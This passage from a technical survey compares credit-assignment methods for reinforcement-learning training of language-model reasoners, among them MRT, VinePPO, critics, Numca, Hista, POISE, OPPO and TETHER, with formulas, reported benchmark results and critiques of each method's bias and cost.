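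A method that adds up later gains can still become partly greedy because of the learning algorithm. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* points out that PPO uses per-step rewards, short-horizon sums and normalised rewards rather than the return of the whole episode. If the critic is untrained and predicts zero everywhere, PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ passes back almost none of the next segment's gain. An exact critic for the shaped rewards removes this problem because the shaping terms cancel.

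### Methods that add up later gains

Rewarding score differences predates today's language models. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau and colleagues (2017) scored each partial translation against a reference translation and rewarded each new word with the change in score. Their critic predicted the sum of the later changes, so a word could also get credit for later score increases it made possible.

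Recent methods mostly apply the idea to search agents, where a turn consists of some reasoning, a search query and its results. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) has a second model answer from the evidence collected so far and rewards each search turn with the change in that answer's score. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, uses a checkpoint reward, the correctness of a probed answer, as its potential. It treats the shaping theorem as a "soundness argument" rather than a guarantee for the whole system, because it also normalises rewards within groups.

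*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sampled answer with a probability. The potential is the logarithm of the probability that a frozen copy of the policy assigns to any accepted answer, given the text up to a turn. Unlike a 0-or-1 score, this measure can increase when a search makes the right answer only somewhat more likely. Because the final potential is zero, the shaping changes every return in a turn by an amount that depends only on the text before the turn. Xie and colleagues describe this as calibrating the baseline.

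Training used PPO at $\lambda = 1$, so later gains counted in full. Average exact-match accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 41.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.2% to 33.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model, with about 12% more computation. PPO's critic could have cancelled the offset if it had predicted the offset perfectly. A plausible reason for the gain is that the potential uses the correct answer, which the critic does not see.

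In theory, shaping with any potential preserves the optimal policy, but the same experiments show that it can still hurt performance when training is limited in length. When a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, supplied the probabilities, the 7-billion-parameter policy reached only 29.0%, well below PPO without shaping. A variant that discards negative gains also did worse than plain PPO, at 35.2%.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, also reward the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer after each turn. They observe that a turn's own gain ignores its effect on later turns, so they add up all later rewards, with a discount factor of 1. Write $L_t$ for the log-probability after turn $t$, and $T$ for the last turn, in which the model gives its answer and earns $R$. Leaving normalisation aside, the multiplier for turn $t$ is

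$$R + L_{T-1} - L_{t-1}.$$

The term $L_{t-1}$ is an admissible baseline, but $L_{T-1}$ stays in the objective, so the policy learns both to answer correctly and to gather evidence that makes the correct answer probable. The policy can therefore learn from a group in which every rollout fails, which no admissible baseline could make possible. Wang and colleagues count this ability among the method's main benefits.

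Normalisation changes the objective further. The method subtracts the group's average gain $\mu$ from each gain and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, so a search that changes nothing receives $-\mu/\sigma$. This penalises extra turns when searches help on average and rewards them when searches mislead on average.

The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 51.9 with GRPO to 60.2 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 32.3 to 48.9 for a 3-billion-parameter one. Training on the gains alone, without the final reward, produced scores of 53.5 and 34.6. Because the method changes the objective as well as the noise, these results support rewarding evidence on search tasks more than they support subtracting an earlier reward.

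### Methods with a short horizon

*CIGPO* (2026) uses nearly the same gain, measured by a frozen reference model, but rewards each evidence-reading turn only for its own gain and computes no returns across turns. If a question asks for the birthplace of a film's director, the search that identifies the director may barely change the probability of the right town, while the next search, which is possible only because of the first, raises it sharply. The second search then receives nearly all the credit.

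*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which trains assistants to ask users useful questions, addresses this. Its method samples several continuations after each question, averages their final returns and adds the question's immediate information gain. In the example of steps A and B, this rule scores A at $0.8 + 0 = 0.8$ and B at $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$. A still scores higher, but by a smaller margin than its final accuracy justifies, because the rule counts B's immediate gain twice.

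### Meta reinforcement fine-tuning

Meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT) is the progress method closest to BRPO, since both make a reasoning model answer from unfinished reasoning. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from cumulative regret, the gap between the model's accuracy and that of the best possible policy, summed over the whole reasoning. The best policy's accuracy is unknown, so MRT rewards progress instead.

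They divide the reasoning into episodes, which begin where the model changes course with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". If $c$ is the text so far and $z_j$ the next episode, its progress is

$$r_{\text{prg}}(z_j; c) = J(\mu(\cdot \mid c, z_j)) - J(\mu(\cdot \mid c)),$$

where $\mu$ is the same model, forced to stop thinking and answer, and $J$ is its expected accuracy. This is the gain of a segment. Training maximises the expected final reward plus a bonus:

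$$\mathbb{E}[R] + \alpha \sum_j \mathbb{E}_{c_{j-1} \sim \pi_{\text{old}},\; z_j \sim \pi}\big[r_{\text{prg}}(z_j; c_{j-1})\big].$$

The horizon depends on which policy generates the contexts. An earlier version of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generates the text before each episode, and the policy in training generates only the episode. Because the contexts are held fixed, an episode earns no bonus for improving the episodes after it. If the policy in training generated everything, the progress terms would telescope to final accuracy minus starting accuracy, and the bonus would only strengthen the ordinary objective. Qu and colleagues used contexts from the old policy to keep updates close to it, as trust-region methods do, and to avoid branching new rollouts from every prefix.

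Qi and colleagues criticise MRT as greedy because it optimises only the progress of the next episode. This is correct for the bonus but not for the whole objective, which also includes the final reward. In the example, A scores 0.8 and B scores $0.5 + 0.2\alpha$, so B scores higher only if $\alpha$ is above 1.5.

The reinforcement learning procedure also looks less greedy than the formula. Qu and colleagues cut a rollout after a random number of episodes, then sample both continuations that reason to the end and answers given right at the cut. They give each continuation one reward adjusted for progress. The continuations share the text before the cut, so the accuracy at the cut is the same for each and acts as a baseline. Each continuation is therefore rewarded for everything up to its final answer.

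Qu and colleagues write that a bonus at the end of the reasoning should in theory be equivalent to bonuses along the way, but with higher variance. The telescoping identity shows that this is true if each episode also receives the bonuses of all later episodes. If each episode receives only its own bonus, step A earns 0 when bonuses are given along the way but 0.5 when the bonus is given at the end.

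Qi and colleagues also object that episodes are ambiguous and that a model might exploit them. Episode boundaries do affect greedy credit. For example, if the model writes step A and its follow-up without a "Wait" between them, they form one episode with a gain of 0.5, and A shares the full credit. The model therefore partly controls when the method measures its progress. Summed gains are less sensitive to this because adding or removing a boundary doesn't change their total. BRPO's fixed token budgets remove the model's control over the boundaries, but they can cut the reasoning in the middle of a step.

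### What the reported scores can settle

MRT improved on GRPO in both of its main comparisons. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 44.9% before training, 46.0% with GRPO and 47.1% with MRT. For DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, the figures were 54.5%, 55.0% and 55.9%. Qu and colleagues accurately describe MRT's gain as two to three times as large as GRPO's, but the absolute differences between the two methods are only 1.1 and 0.9 points. Ordinary outcome-reward training also needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as MRT for the same accuracy. An explicit length penalty lowered DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview's average to 50.8%.

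Qi and colleagues support their criticism by comparing scores on AIME 2024, reporting 32.7% for their system and 30.3% for MRT. Both systems started from the same model but differed in most other respects.

| | MRT | AnytimeReasoner, base |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 4,000 | 40,315 |
| Token limit in the evaluation | About 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Accuracy before training | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Accuracy with GRPO | 29.8% | 28.9% |
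| Accuracy with the full method | 30.3% | 32.7% |

Plain GRPO gained 6.6 points in one setting and 1.1 in the other. That difference is larger than the 2.4 points between the two methods, so the comparison is weak evidence about greedy horizons. The 32.7% also comes from the base version, which trains its reasoning only on the final reward and does not reward progress over a longer horizon.

Comparisons within each paper are fairer. On AIME 2024, AnytimeReasoner beats GRPO by 3.8 points and MRT beats it by 0.5. With 30 problems and 20 samples for each, MRT's lead is three more correct answers out of 600, though its lead was 2.7 points on the other starting model. AnytimeReasoner's larger lead includes the effect of its separate answer training. Measuring how much a greedy horizon hurts performance would require two runs with the same model, data and checkpoints, one rewarding each segment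 only for its own gain and the other rewarding it for all later gains as well.

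## Other ways to estimate what a prefix is worth

A checkpoint reward measures how good the model's answer would be if it stopped reasoning now, while the prefix value measures how good the final answer will be, on average, if it continues. BRPO uses the checkpoint reward as a substitute for the prefix value that takes less compute, but the two can differ widely. After step A in the previous section's example, the model would be right 30% of the time if it stopped and 80% if it continued.

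For rewards of 0 or 1, the decomposition that Zeng and colleagues use for a prompt's average also applies to a prefix with value $V$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2 \mid s\big] = V(1-V) + (V-b)^2.$$

Only the second term, the baseline's squared error, depends on the baseline. After step A, the two terms add up to 0.16 if the baseline is the exact prefix value, 0.18 if it is the policy's average success rate of 0.65, and 0.41 if it is the checkpoint reward of 0.3. An estimate of the prefix value could therefore do better than either substitute, if it is accurate enough and doesn't take too much computation.

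### Restarting from intermediate prefixes

The most direct estimate comes from letting the model finish the text several times and averaging the rewards. In VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues split each response into reasoning steps, roughly at sentence boundaries. They then sample $K$ new continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ from the start of each step:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k).$$

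By default, $K$ is 9. Every token in a step that leads from prefix $s$ to prefix $s'$ gets the multiplier $\hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$. In the last step, the observed reward replaces $\hat V(s')$. The continuations are used only to estimate values, and the policy does not train on them.

VinePPO also replaces the observed return with an average over $K$ new samples from the policy, which removes noise that no baseline can remove. Using a critic's predictions instead would introduce bias, but the sample average has the correct expected value for any $K$. The gradient therefore stays unbiased, apart from the effect of PPO's usual rescaling of the multipliers in each batch.

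The next table shows the mean squared multiplier at two steps in the earlier problem that the policy solves half the time. The first step moves the value to 0.9 or 0.1, and the second, later step leaves the value unchanged.

| Multiplier | Deciding step | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus exact group mean | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reward minus exact prefix value | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| VinePPO, 1 continuation | 0.50 | 0.18 |
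| VinePPO, 3 continuations | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| VinePPO, 9 continuations | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Of the 0.20 in the last row, 0.16 is the true effect of the step. With a single continuation, the estimates are so noisy that the deciding step gets a worse multiplier than it would with the group mean.

Examples from training show both the benefit and the remaining noise. In a problem about the vertex of a parabola, the two steps that complete the square received +0.2 and +0.5, and every other step received 0. In another problem, about writing a sum as a single fraction, two consecutive routine steps received -0.3 and +0.4. Sampling error could explain this pair, because the value estimated between the two steps is added in the first multiplier and subtracted in the second. If that estimate is too low, the first multiplier falls and the second rises. With nine continuations, the standard error of the estimate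 is 0.17 when the true value is 0.5.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on the competition problems in MATH and the school problems in GSM8K. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two methods that don't use policy gradients. Its lead was larger on MATH, where PPO reached 42.8% with DeepSeekMath 7B. The comparison with PPO is unusually well controlled because only the value estimates differed, and VinePPO used settings that the researchers had tuned for PPO.

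| Model | PPO, time per update | VinePPO, time per update | Updates to match PPO's best accuracy | Time to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 s | 380 s | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8 times fewer | 1.51 times less |

The figures are consistent for the larger model, but for the smaller one, one-ninth as many updates, each taking 4.75 times as long, would give a speed-up of about 1.9. The reported 3.0 is therefore possible only if the early updates were faster than average. In tests with 1, 3 and 9 continuations on the smaller model, more continuations gave higher accuracy and also reached a given accuracy sooner.

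These responses had at most 1,024 tokens, and VinePPO needs much more sampling for longer ones. A response with ten steps needs 90 continuations, which together are about as long as 50 complete responses. If those ten steps contained 8,000 tokens of reasoning, the continuations would add about 400,000 tokens per rollout, compared with at most 2,048 for BRPO's early answers. VinePPO could restart from fewer points, but each multiplier would then apply to a longer stretch of text.

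### Whether value-based credit punishes useful detours

The technical report on Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot released in January 2025, argues against assigning credit with a value function, even an accurate one. If the model takes a wrong step, notices the error and recovers, the value function would give the wrong step a negative advantage, although such detours teach the model to find and correct its mistakes. Moonshot therefore trained without a value function and rewarded the final answer.

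However, rewarding only the final answer penalises the detour just as much on average. Suppose the policy succeeds 80% of the time from a prefix, and 60% of the time after a wrong step. With a baseline of 0.8, the wrong step gets +0.2 in the 60% of rollouts that recover and -0.8 in the other 40%, an average of -0.2. VinePPO, with accurate estimates, gives it -0.2 every time. If the model then recovers fully, VinePPO gives the recovery +0.4, whereas the group mean gives +0.2 to both the wrong step and the recovery, so value-based credit reinforces the recovery more strongly in those rollouts.

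The objection is stronger against a biased critic. If a critic underestimates how often the model recovers from detours, and its predictions replace part of the return, training will discourage harmless detours. A detour may also be worth more to a later policy that recovers better, but an outcome reward doesn't capture this either, because its expected gradient also depends on what the current policy can do.

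### Tree-shaped rollouts

A tree of rollouts gives similar estimates without discarding the continuations. The model starts several responses to a prompt, splits each into several branches partway through, and keeps splitting the branches until they end. The value of a branching point is the average reward of all the complete responses that pass through it. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) mentions TreeRL and SPO as methods of this general kind and describes SPO as pooling the outcomes of responses that share a prefix.

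Suppose the model splits in two at the start, after one third of the text and after two thirds. This gives eight complete responses from 14 segments of text, while eight separate responses would take 24. The average at the start covers eight responses, each average at one third covers four, and each at two thirds covers two. The estimates use fewer samples later in the text, where a prefix-based baseline could otherwise help most. The eight responses also have only two different openings, so they vary less than eight separate responses would.

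A branching point's average includes the branch that the algorithm is scoring. This causes the same harmless rescaling as the group mean in GRPO if every branching point has the same number of branches. If the number varies, tokens count half as much as they should after a two-way split and three quarters as much as they should after a four-way split.

### What PPO's critic learns

A critic avoids repeated sampling by learning to predict the prefix value from the text. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built the State Value Estimation Benchmark (SVEB) in *Hista and Numca* to test such predictions. They cut responses at random points, sampled 20 continuations from each and used the average reward as the reference value. A method's score is its mean absolute error against these references. Because the references are noisy, even exact predictions would have an average error of about 0.09 for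 prefixes with a value of 0.5.

The main test used about 1,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 prefixes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The policy stayed fixed, which should make prefix values easier for the critic to estimate than in real training. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic had an error of 0.161 on problems outside its training data, compared with 0.164 for the group mean of 40 rollouts. Its error on problems from its training data was 0.152. With $\lambda = 0.95$, its error on problems outside the training data rose to 0.169.

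Chen and colleagues also compared the two estimates directly and found that their differences clustered around zero. They conclude that the critic collapses to the group mean and learns how hard a problem is but little about how well a particular attempt is going. The critic therefore fails as a baseline meant to use the prefix. But it matched an average of 40 rollouts without seeing any reward for the problem, which is useful because GRPO usually has far fewer rollouts per prompt.

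Kazemnejad and colleagues tested more directly whether a critic ranks good reasoning above bad. They sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix, estimated the value of each with 256 continuations and checked whether the critic scored the best one highest. For most of training, their 7-billion-parameter critic did little better than random choice. Its errors also grew towards the end of the reasoning, while VinePPO's shrank. The researchers suspect that the critic memorised common openings and could not generalise to the more varied text that follows.

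The same study reports explained variances between 0.7 and 0.9 for its critics, measured against sampled prefix values rather than single returns. Most of the variation in prefix values may come from the difficulty of the problem, which would reconcile these figures with the ranking result. For example, if values have a variance of 0.095 across problems and 0.005 among alternative steps, a critic that predicts only from problem difficulty explains 95% of the total variance but ranks the steps no better than chance. A high explained variance across many prompts is therefore weak evidence that a critic improves on the group mean.

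### Whether a critic is worth its cost

Results like these support the view that a critic doesn't help enough to justify training one. The best-known example of training without a critic is DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 reasoning model that made GRPO popular. Its developers tested PPO and found that it performed better at $\lambda = 1$ than at 0.95. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that the comparison included only these two values. It therefore left out settings just below 1, where both of their own critics did better.

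Training a critic takes extra memory and processors, though. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser need 112 gigabytes of memory. Venkatraman and colleagues added two eight-processor machines to runs that otherwise needed two to four such machines. Their ordinary critic did better than the group mean on a mixture of reasoning tasks, slightly worse on predicting program inputs and outputs, and worse on Sudoku. They gave the critic only 20 updates before policy training began, and earlier work had found that training it longer beforehand helps.

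The objection therefore seems right for ordinary critics with little preparation. But VinePPO improved on PPO by changing only the value estimates, so accurate prefix values can still be useful.

### Grouping similar prefixes

Chen and colleagues propose two methods that estimate prefix values from rollouts the training program already has. If two attempts at the same problem have reached a similar point, the outcome of one helps predict the outcome of the other.

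The first method, Numca, treats rollouts as being at a similar point when the same set of numbers has appeared in their text so far. It estimates the value of that point by averaging the final rewards of all rollouts that reach it. For example, if four rollouts reach the set {12, 35} and three of them end correctly, the estimated value is 0.75. The method needs only a lookup table, so the extra computation is negligible.

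Their second method, Hista, compares prefixes by their hidden states, the vectors the language model computes internally for each token. It compresses these vectors and measures the distance between two prefixes by matching each vector in the longer one to its nearest vector in the shorter one. It then estimates a prefix's value by averaging the final rewards of the most similar prefixes for the same prompt, giving closer prefixes more weight.

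In the first test with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Numca had a lower error than the group mean on mathematics (0.136 against 0.164). Its error was slightly higher on science questions (0.217 against 0.215). The next table gives the errors for a 3-billion-parameter model on all five parts of the benchmark. The group mean, Numca and Hista use 40 rollouts.

| Method | Number-heavy maths | General maths | Science | General questions | Programming |
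|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| Critic, on its training problems | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| One new continuation | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| Two new continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Three new continuations | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

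Numca's best result comes from a part of the benchmark that suits it, because Chen and colleagues kept only problems whose reasoning introduces more than four new numbers. Hista is more broadly useful and about as accurate as two new continuations from each prefix. One new continuation is worse than the group mean in every column, so other baselines that rely on a single sampled outcome may also do poorly.

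Both methods have a problem with bias. In Numca's published algorithm, the average includes the rollout being scored. If $n$ rollouts share a set of numbers, each one's advantage is $(n-1)/n$ times the leave-one-out advantage. Since $n$ changes along the text, tokens after common openings count more than tokens after unusual ones. Once a rollout has a set of numbers that no other rollout shares, its baseline equals its own reward and its advantage is zero, so the rest of the response gets no update. This becomes more likely as a response gets longer.

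Hista compares each prefix with every other prefix of the same prompt. As described, this includes prefixes from the same rollout, which are likely to be among the most similar and carry that rollout's final reward. Some of them come after the token being scored, so the token can influence the weights as well as the reward, and the error is no longer a simple rescaling. Using only prefixes from other rollouts would make both baselines admissible with almost no extra work, though the estimates might become less accurate.

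The gains in training were small. Numca raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model from 74.6% to 76.0% on MATH-500 and from 84.8% to 86.4% on GSM8K, but lowered it from 11.3% to 10.4% on AIME. Chen and colleagues added Hista to DAPO, a successor of GRPO, and trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 1.6 points for Qwen2.5 base models. For the newer Qwen3 models, it rose by 1.3 to 2.3 points at three sizes and fell by 0.4 points at another. Accuracy rose in most cases, but Singh and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that any single gain of this size could be due to chance.

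### Reading value from the policy's own computations

A small predictor can also use the hidden states directly. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) trains one, called a probe, as part of its method, POISE. The probe is a linear regression on hidden states from the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, and on measures of the model's uncertainty about its tokens. The policy has already computed these inputs, so the probe adds little computation.

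POISE estimates the average reward for the prompt, not the value of a prefix, and applies one baseline to the whole response. The hidden states at the end of the reasoning depend on every earlier token, so a baseline computed from them would be inadmissible for that response. POISE therefore samples two responses per prompt and uses the hidden states of each to predict the baseline for the other.

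A comparison on Qwen3-4B shows how much this precaution matters. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | 25.8 |
| POISE, baseline from the same response | 1 | 40.7 |
| POISE, prompt features only | 1 | 47.5 |
| PPO with a full-size critic | 1 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 50.1 |

Using hidden states from the same response scored 9.4 points below the full method and 6.8 points below ignoring the response. This is strong evidence that a more informative baseline can hurt training if it breaks the admissibility condition. POISE's 0.8-point lead over PPO is much less certain, but POISE achieved it without a second large model.

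POISE needs only two responses per prompt, which leaves room for more prompts in a batch. With $B$ responses in total and $m$ per prompt, Choi and colleagues write the covariance of the gradient estimate as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\Sigma_{\text{within}} + \frac{m}{B}\Sigma_{\text{between}}.$$

The first term is the noise among responses to the same prompt. The second comes from differences between prompts, and it grows with $m$ because a batch covers only $B/m$ prompts. With Qwen3-4B trained on six kinds of task, POISE averaged 58.1, compared with 56.4 for RLOO with two responses per prompt and 56.8 for DAPO with eight. RLOO used the same number of prompts and responses as POISE, so the 1.7-point difference comes from the baseline.

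A probe on the language model's hidden states could also estimate prefix values. The hidden state at a token depends only on the text up to that token, so a prediction from the state just before the current token is an admissible baseline for the current token. Singh and colleagues' small critic worked this way, with the mixed results described earlier.

OPPO estimates prefix values from the policy's token probabilities. It computes the probability of each token twice, once normally and once with the correct answer added to the prompt. Let $\rho_t$ be the second probability divided by the first. A token that becomes more likely when the model knows the answer counts as evidence of eventual success, and OPPO adds this evidence to the log-odds:

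$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} + \log \rho_t.$$

This takes one extra pass through the model and no new rollouts. However, Bayes' rule requires a ratio whose denominator is the token's probability in failed attempts. OPPO uses the token's overall probability instead, which makes the updates too small. If the value is 0.5 and a token is 1.8 times as likely in successful attempts as it is overall, the value should rise to 0.9, but OPPO's formula gives 0.64. The paper acknowledges that this gap is largest near 0.5, but reports that the estimates matched actual success rates well at three points along the response.

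The estimate depends only on the prefix and the reference answer, so it would be an admissible baseline. OPPO instead uses the change in value as the multiplier and forces its sign to match the outcome of the whole response. A good step in a failed attempt then gets a negative multiplier, which biases the gradient. OPPO's reported gains over GRPO and related methods reach 6.0 points on the 2023 AMC and 5.2 on the 2024 AIME. These results support the complete method but do not test the estimate as a baseline.

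### Critics with extra information

Another solution is to make the critic's task easier by giving it information hidden from the policy. Such a critic is called a privileged value function. Venkatraman and colleagues gave theirs the reference answer on the mixture of reasoning tasks, the solved grid on Sudoku, and the other three responses with their rewards on the program tasks.

An ideal critic would gain nothing from any of these, because the problem already determines the correct answer, and other responses to the same prompt are independent of how the current one will end. They help only in practice, by making the critic's task easier. To value a half-filled Sudoku grid, an ordinary critic has to work out whether the entries so far allow a solution, which means solving much of the puzzle. If it is given the solved grid, it only needs to compare the two.

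This fits the earlier finding that the extra information raised explained variance and reward most on Sudoku. The privileged critic also beat the group mean in all three settings where the researchers tested both. The program tasks are especially informative because other responses are available even when no reference answer exists. On these tasks, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean, and the critic given the other responses did better.

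The group mean used less hardware than either critic. The researchers matched the number of rollouts, not total computation, so it is unclear whether a privileged critic would still do better if the group-mean run had the same resources and used them to generate more rollouts.

### Letting the data set the critic's weight

TETHER is Venkatraman and colleagues' name for their mixture of a critic's prediction $V_\phi(s_t)$ and the leave-one-out mean $b^{\text{LOO}}$, which protects training from a poor critic:

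$$b_t = (1-w)\,b^{\text{LOO}} + w\,V_\phi(s_t).$$

The weight $w$ starts at zero, so training begins with the leave-one-out mean. After each batch, the least-squares fit gives

$$w^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b^{\text{LOO}})(V_\phi - b^{\text{LOO}})\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\phi - b^{\text{LOO}})^2\big]}.$$

A moving average that keeps 95% of the old weight at each step then sets the weight for the next batch. The numerator is large when the critic's estimates differ from the mean in the right direction, and the denominator limits the weight when they differ too much.

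For the example where one step moves the value from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1, the table gives the mean squared advantage after that step, assuming the prompt's average is exact and the critic's errors are random.

| Critic's typical error | Group mean alone | Critic alone | Best weight on the critic | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
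| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

Even a critic that is worse than the group mean on its own improves the mixture, because its errors differ from the group mean's. EVPO, a related method, uses the critic when the critic's explained variance is positive and the group mean otherwise. In the last row, it would use the group mean and leave 0.25.

TETHER produced better policies than the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the group mean on the mixture of reasoning tasks and on formal mathematics proofs, and matched it on the program tasks. On Sudoku, it closed much of the gap between the ordinary critic and the group mean, but still did worse than the group mean.

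A single weight also applies equally at every position in the text, although a nearly complete Sudoku grid is much easier to judge than an empty one. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore suggest fitting a separate weight for each range of positions. BRPO already varies its weights by position but fixes them in advance. The same least-squares fit could instead set them from data, which would also show how early a checkpoint reward becomes useful for each kind of task.

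### The methods side by side

| Method | Information used | Extra compute | Bias | Evidence and main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRPO | Earlier checkpoint rewards and the group mean | Under 10% over GRPO | Slight tilt from the group mean | Improved AIME in one ablation; measures the answer now, not the prefix value |
| VinePPO | New continuations from each step | 1.9 to 4.8 times PPO's time per update | None before PPO's rescaling | Beat PPO with two models on two datasets; responses up to 1,024 tokens |
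| Tree rollouts | Other rollouts with the same prefix | Fewer tokens than separate rollouts | Constant rescaling if all splits are equal | Fewer samples per estimate later in the text |
| Ordinary critic | Text of the prefix | A second full-size model | None at $\lambda = 1$ | Close to the group mean on SVEB; ranks steps almost at random |
| Numca | Rollouts that contain the same numbers | Negligible | Includes the rollout's own reward | Accurate on number-heavy mathematics; no gain on science |
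| Hista | Rollouts with similar hidden states | Small | Can include the rollout's own reward | About as accurate as two continuations; small gains in training |
| POISE | Hidden states from a second response | Small | None | Beat RLOO by 1.7 points with equal sampling; one baseline per response |
| OPPO | Token probabilities with and without the answer | One extra pass | Forces signs to match the outcome | Gains of up to 6.0 points; no test as a baseline |
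| Privileged critic | Prefix plus an answer or other responses | A second full-size model | None at $\lambda = 1$ | Best policy in four settings; more hardware than the group mean |
| TETHER | Critic and leave-one-out mean | A second full-size model | None at $\lambda = 1$ | Beat the ordinary critic on four tasks; behind the group mean on Sudoku |
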